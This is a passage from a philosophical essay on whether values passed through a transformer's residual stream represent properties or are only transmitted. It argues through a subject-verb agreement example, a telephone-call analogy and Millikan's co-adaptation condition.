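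Copying and representing also have different standards of success. If layer 5 mistakenly writes −1 and the stream preserves it, the value after layer 15 is a perfect copy of what layer 5 wrote but still misrepresents the sentence's subject.

The clearest case of representation is a value that one layer computes and a later layer reads. In "The keys to the cabinet", earlier states may correctly code one noun as plural and another as singular without coding which of them is the subject. A middle layer computes this, and a later layer uses the result to choose the verb. The information was already in the sentence, but the middle layer puts it into a form that the later layer can use. The middle layer can also make a mistake, such as picking the wrong noun, even when every state it draws on is correct. A channel that only copies can't make that kind of mistake, although noise can corrupt what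 it carries. If nothing reads the result, the case for calling it a representation is much weaker.

### The telephone wire

In all three cases, we say that a state represents something partly because a later layer reads it. One objection is that a telephone wire would then represent things too. Suppose Anna phones Ben to say her train is late. The voltage in the wire varies with her voice, and Ben leaves home half an hour later because of it.

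The wire has no content before or after the call, but the pattern of voltages during the call might represent the delay. Using Arsenault's distinction between what an effect is in and what it is of, we can say that the pattern is in the wire but about the train, just as a value can be in the residual stream but about the subject of a sentence. Neither the wire nor the stream has to represent anything by itself.

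But being read isn't enough for a value to represent a property. The earpiece also reads the voltage, and it turns it into sound in the same way whether Anna is telling the truth, lying or coughing. Ben does something that works out well only if the train is late. An attention head that copies whatever it finds is like the earpiece. The layers that favour "are" resemble Ben in this respect, because their choice is right only if the subject is plural. If nothing uses a value the way Ben does, the value is at most transmitted.

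Even under this condition, the light between the snow and my eye seems to count as a representation, since I use it to avoid slipping. We could exclude it by also requiring, as Millikan does, that the source and the reader have adapted to each other. Anna and Ben share a language, and training fitted the layers of a network to one another, but snow did not become white so that people could see it. Ripe fruit is a harder case, because it may have evolved its colour partly to attract animals. The light from a ripe apple might therefore represent ripeness under this requirement, which doesn't seem absurd.

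Someone could still object that the voltages have content only because Anna and Ben mean something by them, and that nobody means anything by the values passed between a transformer's layers. This objection is serious, but it isn't specific to channels, because if training and successful use can't give content to a value in the residual stream, they can't give it to the activations inside the layers either.
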